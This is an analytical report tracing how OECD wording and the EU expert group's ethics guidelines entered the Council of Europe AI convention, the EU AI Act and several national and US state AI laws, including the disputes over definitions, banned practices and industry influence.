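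The Commission may still have been among those who wanted the OECD definition. Business observers in the committee also asked for it, and the OECD itself took part in the negotiations. Of the OECD's 38 member countries, 34 had seats in Strasbourg, 27 as Council of Europe members and seven among the eleven other states that joined the talks. Nearly every government that had approved the definition in Paris in November was therefore considering it again in December. With governments, companies and perhaps the Commission all in favour, it's impossible to say whose request mattered, and probably none was needed. Without the OECD's revision, Article 2 would have started from the committee's own text.

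Paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report credits the OECD a second time. The convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, where the July draft's article on scope had "design, development, use and decommissioning". The treaty does not list the activities, but in the Explanatory Report the drafters gave eight examples, from planning and design through data collection, testing and deployment to retirement, "drawing inspiration from the latest work of OECD".

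The Explanatory Report borrows more from the OECD than "inspiration" suggests. Its remark that these activities "often take place in an iterative manner and are not necessarily sequential" repeats a 2019 OECD sentence, with "phases" changed to "activities". Its longer list of stages resembles the one that the OECD's governments adopted on 3 May 2024, about seven weeks after the committee had finished the treaty text, so the drafters seem to have worked from unfinished OECD material. The effect on the law is slight, because the Explanatory Report is not binding and the drafters meant to cover every activity with or without a list. The word "lifecycle" is also too common to prove OECD influence, since UNESCO used it in 2021 and the Council of the EU defined it in its 2022 position.

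### Which systems the two laws cover

Two laws with the same definition of AI can still cover different software, depending on how "infers" is interpreted. The OECD interprets the word broadly. *What is AI*, its explanation of the memorandum that accompanies the definition, describes a continuum with "no clear red line" between AI and other software. The OECD includes symbolic systems, in which a machine reasons with knowledge and rules that people have written down. It also warns that a simple system can be risky, and it leaves countries to add narrower criteria for particular uses.

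The EU reads the definition more narrowly. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", wording that dates from the Council's 2022 position. Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to amend a list of techniques but required it to write guidelines on the definition, which it published in February 2025. The guidelines exclude four kinds of system: those that improve mathematical optimisation, those that do basic data processing, those that use classical heuristics, and those that make simple predictions.

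| System | Commission's 2021 annex | OECD's explanation of 2024 | Commission's 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that recognises images | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Expert system that diagnoses patients from rules supplied by doctors | Covered | Covered | Covered, because it reasons from encoded knowledge |
| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula | Covered, as a search method | Covered: IBM's Deep Blue is one of its examples | Not covered, as a classical heuristic |
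| Logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from data | Covered, as a statistical approach | Covered on a plain reading, since it derives a model from data | Not covered where it stays within "basic data processing" |
| Forecast that repeats the historical average | Covered on a literal reading | Unclear | Not covered, as simple prediction |

The OECD and the Commission disagree most sharply about chess programs. According to the OECD, engineers gave Deep Blue the rules, and its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how a game might continue. The Commission's guidelines give a chess program of this general type as an example of something that is not an AI system, because it can assess positions without learning from data. That reason is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' inclusion of expert systems, which don't learn from data either.

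Logistic regression matters far more in practice, because lenders have used it for decades and the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that such methods can infer, which is the core of the definition, but excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. It suggests long and established use as one sign of this. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the maker of a regression-based credit model would have had no argument for escaping the Act. Under the guidelines it has an uncertain one, because the passage is about optimisation methods and the same model could be put to a different use. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

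The convention's drafters adopted the OECD's wording and, in part of the Explanatory Report, the EU's interpretation of it. Paragraph 24 of the report contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems based on the rules defined solely by natural persons", which closely follows recital 12 of the AI Act and has no counterpart in the OECD's definition. But the same paragraph refers readers to the OECD's memorandum, which treats hand-written knowledge and rules as possible components of an AI system. The report therefore supports both a reading that excludes systems based solely on human-written rules and one that may include them.

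Paragraph 24 also lets each party specify the definition further in its own law, but "without limiting its scope". The EU has promised to meet the convention's obligations for private companies through the AI Act, so it may fall short if the Commission's exclusions make the Act's definition narrower than the convention's. For example, a regression model that wrongly refuses people loans could fall under the convention's definition while the Commission's guidelines put it outside the Act.

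## OECD wording in national and state laws

The governments that negotiated the AI Act and the convention were largely the same ones that had approved the OECD's definition, so it is not very surprising that both texts use it. US state legislators have no seat at the OECD, and Vietnam, which passed an AI law in 2025, is not a member. Where laws like theirs use the OECD's wording, lawmakers chose a definition they had not helped negotiate.

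In the table, "copied" means the text repeats a whole OECD sentence with trivial changes, "adapted" means it uses recognisable OECD phrases that the drafters cut, rearranged or added to, and "independent" means it contains no distinctive OECD phrase.

| Law | Date | In force? | Definition of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Jan 2021 | Yes | Copied from the OECD's 2019 text, with an addition |
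| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | May 2024 | Never took effect; repealed May 2026 | Adapted from the 2023 text |
| California AB 2885 | Sept 2024 | Since Jan 2025 | Adapted from the 2023 text |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Dec 2024 | Since Jan 2026 | Adapted, mixing 2019 and 2023 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | Since 2025 | Independent |
| Texas HB 149 | June 2025 | Since Jan 2026 | Copied, apparently from Colorado |
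| California SB 53 | Sept 2025 | Since Jan 2026 | Copied from AB 2885 |
| Vietnam's AI law | Dec 2025 | Since March 2026 | Adapted, apparently from the EU AI Act |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 2026 | From Jan 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Independent |

### Congress and the expert group's discarded passage

The US act of 2020 organises federal AI research and coordinates agencies. Its definition of AI, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), covers machine-based systems that predict, recommend or decide to meet objectives set by people. The definition's first sentence is identical to that of the OECD's 2019 definition except for one comma.

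Congress dropped the second sentence of the OECD definition, on autonomy, and added the expert group's fuller description of how a system perceives, abstracts and infers, which the OECD's governments had left out. The expert group's description covered models built manually or automatically, but Congress kept only the automated kind. Of the statutes compared here, this one uses the most of the multistakeholder expert group's wording.

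Congress could have reused its own definition of AI from a 2018 defence act, which described AI partly by comparison with people, in phrases such as "acts like a human". *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, describes this earlier definition in a 2026 handbook on legal definitions of AI from Aspen Digital, a US policy programme. Because Congress passed over that definition, the OECD text almost certainly changed the wording of the later act. It did not change any company's obligations, because the definition only sets the subject of a research programme.

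The U.S. Code (2024) still has "a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in November 2023. Presidents Biden and Trump used the 2020 definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, according to Walker's entry in the handbook, while a 2025 White House budget office memorandum used the 2018 one.

### California's bill analysis

California's legislature documented its source better than any other body in the table. AB 2885 put a single definition of AI into the state's Government Code and pointed other statutes to it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their analysis for an April 2024 hearing, *AB 2885* (2024), that the language was "derived from a definition developed by" the OECD, with minor changes. They quoted the OECD's 2023 sentence in full, and the committee proposed an amendment about autonomy to bring the bill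 "fully in line with commonly accepted international definitions". The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill (AB-2885)*.

This is direct evidence of where the wording came from, as strong as the convention's Explanatory Report. The staff also explained why California legislators would want an international definition. Sixty-three bills and resolutions in that session mentioned AI, against 13 in 2021–2022, and the bill's author feared definitions that would conflict with one another and with those of other major markets.

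California's definition covers an "engineered or machine-based system". The staff thought that "engineered", which is not in the OECD's definition, came from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. They liked the addition because future AI might run on something other than machines, such as lab-grown brain tissue. The rest of the NIST definition repeats the OECD's 2019 text almost word for word, so California borrowed from the OECD both directly and through NIST.

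The staff also listed how twelve other bills defined AI, five months after the OECD's revision. Eight still had the 2019 phrase about human-defined objectives, two had the 2023 wording, and two compared machines with human intelligence instead. Ten of the twelve definitions therefore derive from the OECD's, but several drafters had plainly not worked from the OECD's own text. Three bills include the passage on perceiving and abstracting as Congress had shortened it, without "manually". Another, SB 1047, puts "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" in the main sentence, as the EU AI Act does and the OECD never did.

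Legislative staff similarly told Garcia and Tursman, who wrote the introduction and timeline of the Aspen Digital handbook, that drafters copy definitions whole, change them slightly or combine them, often without noticing the assumptions behind them. The Oregon legislature's Joint Task Force on Artificial Intelligence recommended the OECD's Principles as a source for AI terms, along with the EU AI Act, an international technical standard and a professional association's glossary.

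After AB 2885, California drafters could take their definition of AI from state law instead of the OECD. SB 53, the 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, repeats AB 2885's sentence word for word, but uses it to define an AI "model" rather than AI in general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of a bill on legal responsibility for harm, restates the AB 2885 definition simply as existing law.

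### Colorado's sentence in Texas

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for "any explicit or implicit objective", "infers from the inputs ..." how to produce its outputs. This is recognisably the OECD's 2023 sentence, but the drafters listed the outputs alphabetically (content, decisions, predictions, recommendations), which removed the ordering that had revealed the EU negotiators' source. They also dropped the words on autonomy and adaptiveness, where the OECD and EU texts differ. In the Aspen Digital handbook, Tursman credits the OECD, while Rumman Chowdhury's entry on Colorado points to drafts of the EU Act and to NIST, and Colorado's wording is consistent with either account.

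Texas is a cleaner test because its bill's definition of AI changed during drafting. As first filed, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* defined an AI system as the use of machine learning to train statistical models. A draft stored by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2025) in April still had a similar definition, with examples such as computer vision. A later version, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, apparently from the Senate committee, uses Colorado's sentence instead, including the singular "objective" and the alphabetical order of the outputs. The committee finished with the bill on 21 May and the governor acted on 22 June, according to LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025).

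Two drafters adapting the OECD's text independently would be very unlikely to make all the same small edits, so either Texas copied Colorado or both states copied a shared model. It is not known why the Senate committee wanted the change. The law firm Alston & Bird said only that the Texas definition is consistent with Colorado's, which lawyers advising companies in both states would have had reason to welcome.

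By the strict test, the OECD influenced Texas whether the state took the wording directly or through Colorado, because without the 2023 revision both states' sentences would have been different. But if Texas copied Colorado, the two laws are evidence of only one decision to adopt OECD wording. Seven of the nine laws in the table contain OECD wording, but at most four (Congress, Colorado in 2024, California's AB 2885 and South Korea) seem to come from someone choosing an OECD text directly, and Colorado is doubtful.

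Laws that copy the OECD definition from other laws also leave out the OECD's explanation of it. Under that explanation, Deep Blue is AI, but in the Aspen Digital handbook the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell reads the verb "infers" as excluding it. The Texas law applies to every system that meets the definition, with no high-risk category to narrow its scope. Texas judges have only the text of the definition and the statute's instruction to construe the law broadly, without an equivalent of the EU AI Act's recital 12 or the Commission's guidelines.

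Colorado dropped the OECD wording when it replaced its 2024 act. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about a person. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

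The new definition doesn't depend on whether software "infers". The Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether a regression-based credit model counts as AI, but Colorado's rules cover the model if its score materially influences a lending decision. Garcia recommends that legislators at least consider this approach, since a law against unfair decisions may not need a definition of AI. If other states follow Colorado, the OECD's definition will matter less in American law. For now, Texas has a binding law that uses the earlier definition, which Colorado wrote but never applied.

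### South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception, wording that does not come from the OECD. It separately defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations and decisions affecting real and virtual environments, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. The word "real" and the list of three outputs match the OECD's 2019 text, while inference and adaptiveness match the 2023 text.

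Companies may have influenced Korea's choice of definition. BSA, a lobby group for software firms including Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD's definition in its 2023 comments on an earlier version of the Korean bill. This lobbying is better understood as a route for OECD influence than as a competing explanation, because BSA was recommending a definition the OECD had written.

Surprisingly, Japan's 2025 law uses none of the OECD's phrases, even though the OECD had moved its revision forward partly to align with regulation in the EU and Japan. The law refers instead to technologies that artificially replace human cognition, inference and judgement. Japan does use the OECD's work in non-binding documents. In a report to its ministers, the OECD (2024) lists Japan's draft AI guidelines for business among the texts that refer to the OECD's Principles.

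Vietnam's law uses all of the OECD's 2023 phrases in roughly the same order as the AI Act, with autonomy and possible adaptation after deployment placed before the objectives. The law also sorts AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does, so its drafters probably took the OECD's wording from the EU's text.

### Whether the duties came from the Principles

A law's definitions determine whom it covers. It is much harder to establish whether the OECD's Principles also shaped what those people must do, because the Principles are so general that nearly any AI law will be consistent with them.

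In its 2019 text, the OECD asks that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and that those it harms can challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information". Colorado's 2026 law closely matches this on transparency. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

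Since the 1970s, however, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Colorado legislature clearly had those rules in mind, because a lender whose federal notice also meets the state's requirements does not have to send a second one. The EU's data protection law of 2016 had already given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Because these older sources are so close, the resemblance to the OECD text is only weak evidence of OECD influence.

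The Texas disclosure rule has a similar problem. It requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, as the OECD asks, but California had passed a law on undisclosed bots in 2018, before the OECD's Principles existed. Texas also requires disclosure even where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonable consumer. That clause makes most sense as a response to the EU AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act, which both made an exception for obvious cases, because the OECD's text has no such exception.

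The best case for OECD influence concerns robustness, where there is a documented link between the OECD's 2019 Principles and a legal defence in Texas. The Principles call for "a systematic risk management approach" throughout a system's life. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as passed, a company can escape liability if it finds a violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework. According to the OECD, NIST based that framework partly on the Principles and on an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems.

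The OECD probably had little influence by this route, though. Congress had told NIST to write the framework in the same 2020 act that borrowed the OECD's definition of AI, and NIST had already published a cybersecurity risk framework in 2014. The Texas defence also covers compliance with any other nationally or internationally recognised framework. Without the OECD, NIST would very likely still have written a risk framework, and Texas could still have referred to it.

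The accountability principle can't be tested this way. It is a single sentence holding AI actors responsible for proper functioning "based on their roles", and any statute with an enforcer and a fine satisfies it.

The duties whose origins can be identified come from sources other than the OECD. Texas's ban on social scoring by government agencies closely follows Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Both cover unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context and treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour, though Texas also requires intent. The OECD's Principles don't mention social scoring.

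Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 sought to implement that group's report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Opponents then persuaded the legislature to remove independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raise the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The governor's expert group and ordinary lobbying account for the law's main features, while its definition of AI came indirectly from the OECD.

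### The OECD's count of its own uptake

The OECD's account is more generous. In the 2024 report, the OECD told ministers that countries had "started codifying OECD AI Principles into binding, AI-specific legislative and regulatory frameworks". It named the EU, the Council of Europe, Canada and Brazil as building frameworks that cover all sectors. None of these frameworks was in force at the time, and Canada's bill later died in Parliament. For the EU and Council of Europe texts, the report's specific evidence is their use of the OECD's definition of an AI system and of its lifecycle. Most of the report's other explicit examples are strategies, guidelines and white papers, such as the British government's non-binding principles for regulators.

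The main figures come from a database to which officials in 70 jurisdictions are invited, twice a year, to report their AI policies. By January 2024 they had entered 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the EU and the 46 countries that had signed up to the Recommendation. An earlier OECD presentation counted over 600 initiatives from over 60 countries. The OECD's 2023 review relied on the same reporting, and its first review, in 2021, combined the database with discussions among experts.

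Such a count can show that governments are active and which subjects they favour, but not that the Principles caused anything, because an initiative is counted if it fits a principle. The 2024 report's examples for transparency include a 2016 French law, the EU's 2016 data protection law and Norway's 1967 Public Administration Act. All three are consistent with the transparency principle but were passed before it was adopted in 2019.

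A comparison with countries that never signed up would be more informative, and the database allows a crude one. Assuming every jurisdiction reported, the signatories and the EU average about 18 initiatives each, and the other 23 average about seven. But the signatories are mostly rich countries with large AI industries and closer contact with the OECD's staff, so the gap would probably exist without the Recommendation. The report also gives all ten principles the same verdict, that "evidence indicates progress".

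In December 2023, the OECD sent delegates a questionnaire. Few seem to have answered, with one chart based on 17 responses and another on seven. Most respondents said that adhering to the Principles had helped, chiefly by providing a foundation for national strategies and a common reference between countries. The main difficulty they reported was that the Principles were too general to turn easily into "practical, actionable measures". That complaint is better evidence than the thousand entries in the database, because delegates who had chosen to adopt the Principles had little reason to invent it.

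## EU requirements for high-risk AI and the Commission's expert group

Between 2019 and 2021 the European Commission turned general principles into legal duties, which the OECD's delegates had found difficult. It started from seven requirements written by its own High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) and recorded which ones it used, which it dropped and why. The group reported to the Commission, which drafts EU law, so its ideas had a direct route into legislation.

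### The group and its four reports

The Commission chose the expert group's 52 members from nearly 500 applicants and announced them on 14 June 2018, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group's official tasks included helping to prepare "legislative proposals and policy initiatives", according to the register entry reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

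*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) counts 23 expert group members from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Some members left and others replaced them. In answer to a parliamentary question, EU commissioner Breton (2022) gave a final total of 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies.

The group published its first report, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019, after a public draft drew more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). It followed with 33 policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019. Its last two reports were a self-assessment checklist for companies, published on 17 July 2020, and a study of healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector, published on 23 July 2020, as the trade association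 DIGITALEUROPE (2020) announced when the group's mandate ended.

### From seven requirements to Articles 9–15

The guidelines cover AI in general and are not binding. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed making five requirements compulsory for high-risk systems, with extra rules for remotely identifying people by their faces or other biometric data. The legislative proposal of April 2021 set out these requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Negotiators kept the order of the articles and changed only one word in their headings.

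| HLEG requirement, April 2019 | White Paper, February 2020 | AI Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 | Duty |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Article 15, which adds cybersecurity | Duty |
| Transparency | Information for users, record-keeping | Articles 12 and 13 | Duty |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training data | Article 10 | Data governance became a duty. Privacy stayed in data-protection law. |
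| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Quality of training data | Article 10, on checking data for bias | Partly a duty. Inclusive design is voluntary. |
| Accountability | Record-keeping | Articles 11 and 12, on documentation and logs | Partly a duty. Redress went to a separate bill. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | – | Article 95, on codes of conduct | Voluntary |
| – | – | Article 9, on risk management | Duty, with a different origin |

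The European Commission stated in the impact assessment published with its proposal that the five requirements were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG", which more than 350 organisations had piloted. The proposal's explanatory memorandum contains nearly the same sentence. Parliament and the Council also credited the group in the final preamble. They wrote in recital 7 that the high-risk rules should take the guidelines into account, and in recital 27 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) they listed all seven principles and called them non-binding.

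The credit alone is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had spent two years consulting experts and would naturally want to show that it had listened. The footnotes to the impact assessment are stronger evidence. In them, the drafters compared their own list with the HLEG's and a similar one from Parliament, and gave a reason for each omission. They left out privacy because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered it. They expected documentation duties to cover accountability, and the rules on training data to cover non-discrimination. Redress for people harmed by AI was to come from a separate liability law, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025.

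Societal and environmental well-being was the only requirement that the Commission rejected outright, considering it "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". The High-Level Expert Group on AI had added it after publishing its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which listed ten other requirements.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Article 15 is vague too. It asks for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", a passage that *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines. The difference may be that a standards body can set acceptable error rates for a type of product but wouldn't know how to set limits for effects on society. That doesn't explain the environmental half, since electricity use is fairly easy to measure, and the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption.

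Parliament tried to add the missing principles in its June 2023 amendments. The proposed Article 4a would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the group's seven principles, including well-being. Negotiators dropped the article in the trilogue. On these principles, the final Act contains only recital 27 and Article 95, which encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes on matters such as environmental sustainability.

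The Commission's five requirements contain parts of six of the expert group's seven principles. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) oversimplified this by reporting that the Commission had used only five.

The biggest change from the guidelines to the law was in scope. The Commission considered a law for all AI but chose one whose main duties cover only high-risk systems. In its public consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported that limit and 30.6% doubted it. Small and medium-sized companies favoured it by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it. Negotiators later narrowed the scope again by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicts that this exemption "could become an essential way to avoid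 the strict obligations". The group's wording entered the law fairly intact, but most AI systems don't have to comply with it.

The expert group's guidelines also called for an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before development, and for a right to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive impact on someone's life. The Commission's proposal included neither. Parliament added versions of both in 2023, and narrower ones are now Articles 27 and 86 of the AI Act. By then campaigners wanted them too, so it's hard to say how much the group contributed.

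### Product-safety and data-protection law

The best rival explanation is that the Commission already knew how to write this kind of law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace the high-risk chapter to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common approach, dating from 1985, to regulating products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under this approach, a law sets general requirements, standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and manufacturers show that their products comply before selling them. The Commission also wrote in its impact assessment that the AI law would be legislation of this type.

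Product law explains nearly all of the compliance and enforcement procedures, including the CE mark, the conformity assessments and the market inspections. It also explains at least one of the requirements. In the Commission's proposal, Article 9 described risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs "throughout the entire lifecycle" of a system, "requiring regular systematic updating". All three phrases appear in the same order in Annex I to the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. The HLEG had no separate requirement on risk management, and its work isn't needed to explain Article 9. Nor is it needed to explain the technical documentation in Article 11, which manufacturers of regulated products have had to keep for decades.

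Data-protection law mostly kept things off the list, since it was the reason for leaving out privacy and for not adding transparency duties about fully automated decisions. It may also have contributed to the human oversight requirement, through the GDPR's right to human intervention. But the person affected exercises that right after a decision is made, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a system to design it so that somebody can supervise it.

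The group therefore most plausibly made a difference to the duties on data governance (Article 10) and human oversight (Article 14). Neither has a close model in product law, and neither was among the topics that the Commission set for the guidelines in June 2018, before the group first met. Those topics included safety, transparency, privacy and non-discrimination, so the group did not introduce these four.

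Even on oversight and data, the EU might well have adopted similar requirements without the HLEG. The OECD's principles of May 2019 mention human intervention, and Parliament asked for human oversight in 2020. The Commission described its requirements as "largely consistent" with the OECD's and others. Between 55% and 63% of respondents to its consultation rated each requirement as very important, though the Commission had already drawn up the list. The group probably determined how the Commission divided up the subject, and had less effect on whether the subject came up.

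### The dispute over red lines

While writing the guidelines, the group asked two of its members to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to *No red lines*, for which Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group, the list they had after several workshops included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

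Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked for any reference to "non-negotiable" uses to be removed, and that companies threatened to leave over the word. In the December 2018 draft, the proposed red lines had become examples of "critical concerns", according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). The final guidelines still mentioned citizen scoring as a worry, but Legal Futures reported that they asked only that any such system be transparent and fair, with a way to challenge the results.

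Most of this account comes from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as the main opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and didn't answer EUobserver. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) supported Metzinger, but Häggström had worked with him on text that the group rejected. In slides for an event at the European Parliament three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained, and the published text has none. The account of who removed them, and with what threats, rests on testimony.

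Academics as well as companies used threats. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics, said they would withdraw if the draft kept a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control. The group cut the section to a footnote. Industry lost at least once, when Google's representative suggested copying in part of the company's own ethics guidelines and other members refused.

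When the guidelines came out, Metzinger published an op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In the extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that he was not proud of the compromise but that it was still the best text in the world on the subject. He later described ethics washing to Times Higher Education as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

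On that definition, the charge turned out wrong as a forecast about the EU. There was some delay, since the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But the Commission announced plans for binding rules ten months after the guidelines and proposed them 14 months after that. Metzinger's complaint later shifted. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member, criticised the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. According to a summary by Peschl, one of their objections was that the ethical dimension was almost absent.

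Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate for Commission president, and the European Commission described its proposal as a response to explicit requests from Parliament and from the EU's heads of government. The expert group had pointed out gaps in existing law, but politicians had their own reasons to act, so the group's work did not necessarily bring about the legislation.

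### Who supplied the bans in Article 5

The group reversed itself on citizen scoring within three months. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations of June 2019. According to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, the recommendations called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, thought the recommendations far too concerned with spreading AI quickly, but praised the scoring ban and the call for criteria for further red lines.

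The table compares these recommendations with the nine practices that the Act now prohibits.

| Practice banned in Article 5 | HLEG, 2019 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Guidelines warned against it | Banned | Widened |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | No ban | Banned | Widened |
| Social scoring | Ban recommended in June | Banned for public authorities | Extended to companies |
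| Real-time facial recognition by police in public places | Limits on biometrics and mass surveillance | Banned with exceptions | Parliament sought a full ban, but exceptions remain |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | No ban | High-risk, not banned | Parliament added a ban, later narrowed |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No ban | Not banned | Parliament added it |
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Guidelines raised a related concern | Not banned | Parliament added it |
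| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | No ban | Not banned | Parliament added it |
| Generating non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | No ban | Not banned | Added by the 2026 amending law |

The ban on social scoring is the only one directly linked to the group. In the impact assessment, the European Commission wrote that the HLEG had recommended a similar prohibition, and cited the June 2019 report. In the same passage, it also credited an open letter from more than 60 non-governmental organisations and a report by Parliament.

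The timing suggests that the open letter and Parliament had more influence than the group. The group had recommended its ban eight months before the White Paper, yet the White Paper contained no prohibitions. The open letter and Parliament's vote on its report came in January 2021, and the Commission proposed a ban three months later. The group's recommendation seems to have provided useful support once others had put prohibitions on the agenda. The Commission would very likely have proposed banning social scoring without it, because China's social credit plans had made it the obvious example. The Commission also pointed to scoring systems in Denmark and the Netherlands.

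On manipulation, the Commission cited the Council of Europe and UNICEF instead of its own experts. A ban on facial recognition had more public support. In the consultation, 28% of all respondents and 55.4% of those who answered as citizens wanted a general ban in public spaces. The Commission chose a ban with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats.

Campaigners had less success in 2021 with predictive policing. The same letter had asked for a ban, but the Commission wrote that it had considered and rejected one because the high-risk requirements would make such systems transparent and accurate enough. Parliament partly overruled that judgement two years later. By then the HLEG no longer existed and had no say in the four bans that Parliament added, but some of its members continued their work by other means. Access Now had argued for red lines inside the group and kept campaigning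 for them outside it, so one can't neatly divide the credit between the organisation and the forum.

The Act covers some of the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up in 2018. It bans social scoring and restricts facial recognition. It also requires disclosure when people might not realize they are dealing with an AI system, which the group had also recommended in June 2019, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The Act doesn't cover autonomous weapons because it doesn't apply to military uses.

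### Studies of industry's weight in the group

EUobserver counted 56 members of the expert group, of whom 26 represented business, including trade associations, and six represented civil society. Using public information, its reporters found that at least nine academic and civil society members belonged to institutions that received funding from large technology companies. The Commission refused to release members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Internal documents showed that the Commission had first planned to include more experts from civil society and fewer from companies. Breton defended the mix, saying the group's reports covered much more than ethics and required input from companies of different sizes and sectors.

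Funding ties don't show that anyone changed position. Floridi and Andrea Renda, two academics with such ties, told EUobserver that their funders had no influence on their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, said that academics critical of the technology industry are less likely to apply for posts it funds. A committee of respected experts may therefore favor the industry even if funding changed nobody's views.

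The most detailed academic study, *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024), is a close reading of the group's guidelines and policy recommendations. It uses the philosophers Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's theory of political language and treats "trustworthy AI" as an "empty signifier", a term open enough that people who disagree can all support it, much as advocates and opponents of economic growth can both support "sustainability". The guidelines ask for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, which Stamboliev and Christiaens associate with lawyers, ethicists and industry respectively. They conclude that industry's demands dominate those of the other two groups.

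The study's method suits the question of whose priorities shaped the guidelines, and the red-lines dispute is consistent with its findings. But the study deliberately excludes the AI Act, so it provides no evidence on whether industry's advantage carried over into the law. Even if companies dominated the group, it could still have supplied duties that companies did not want.

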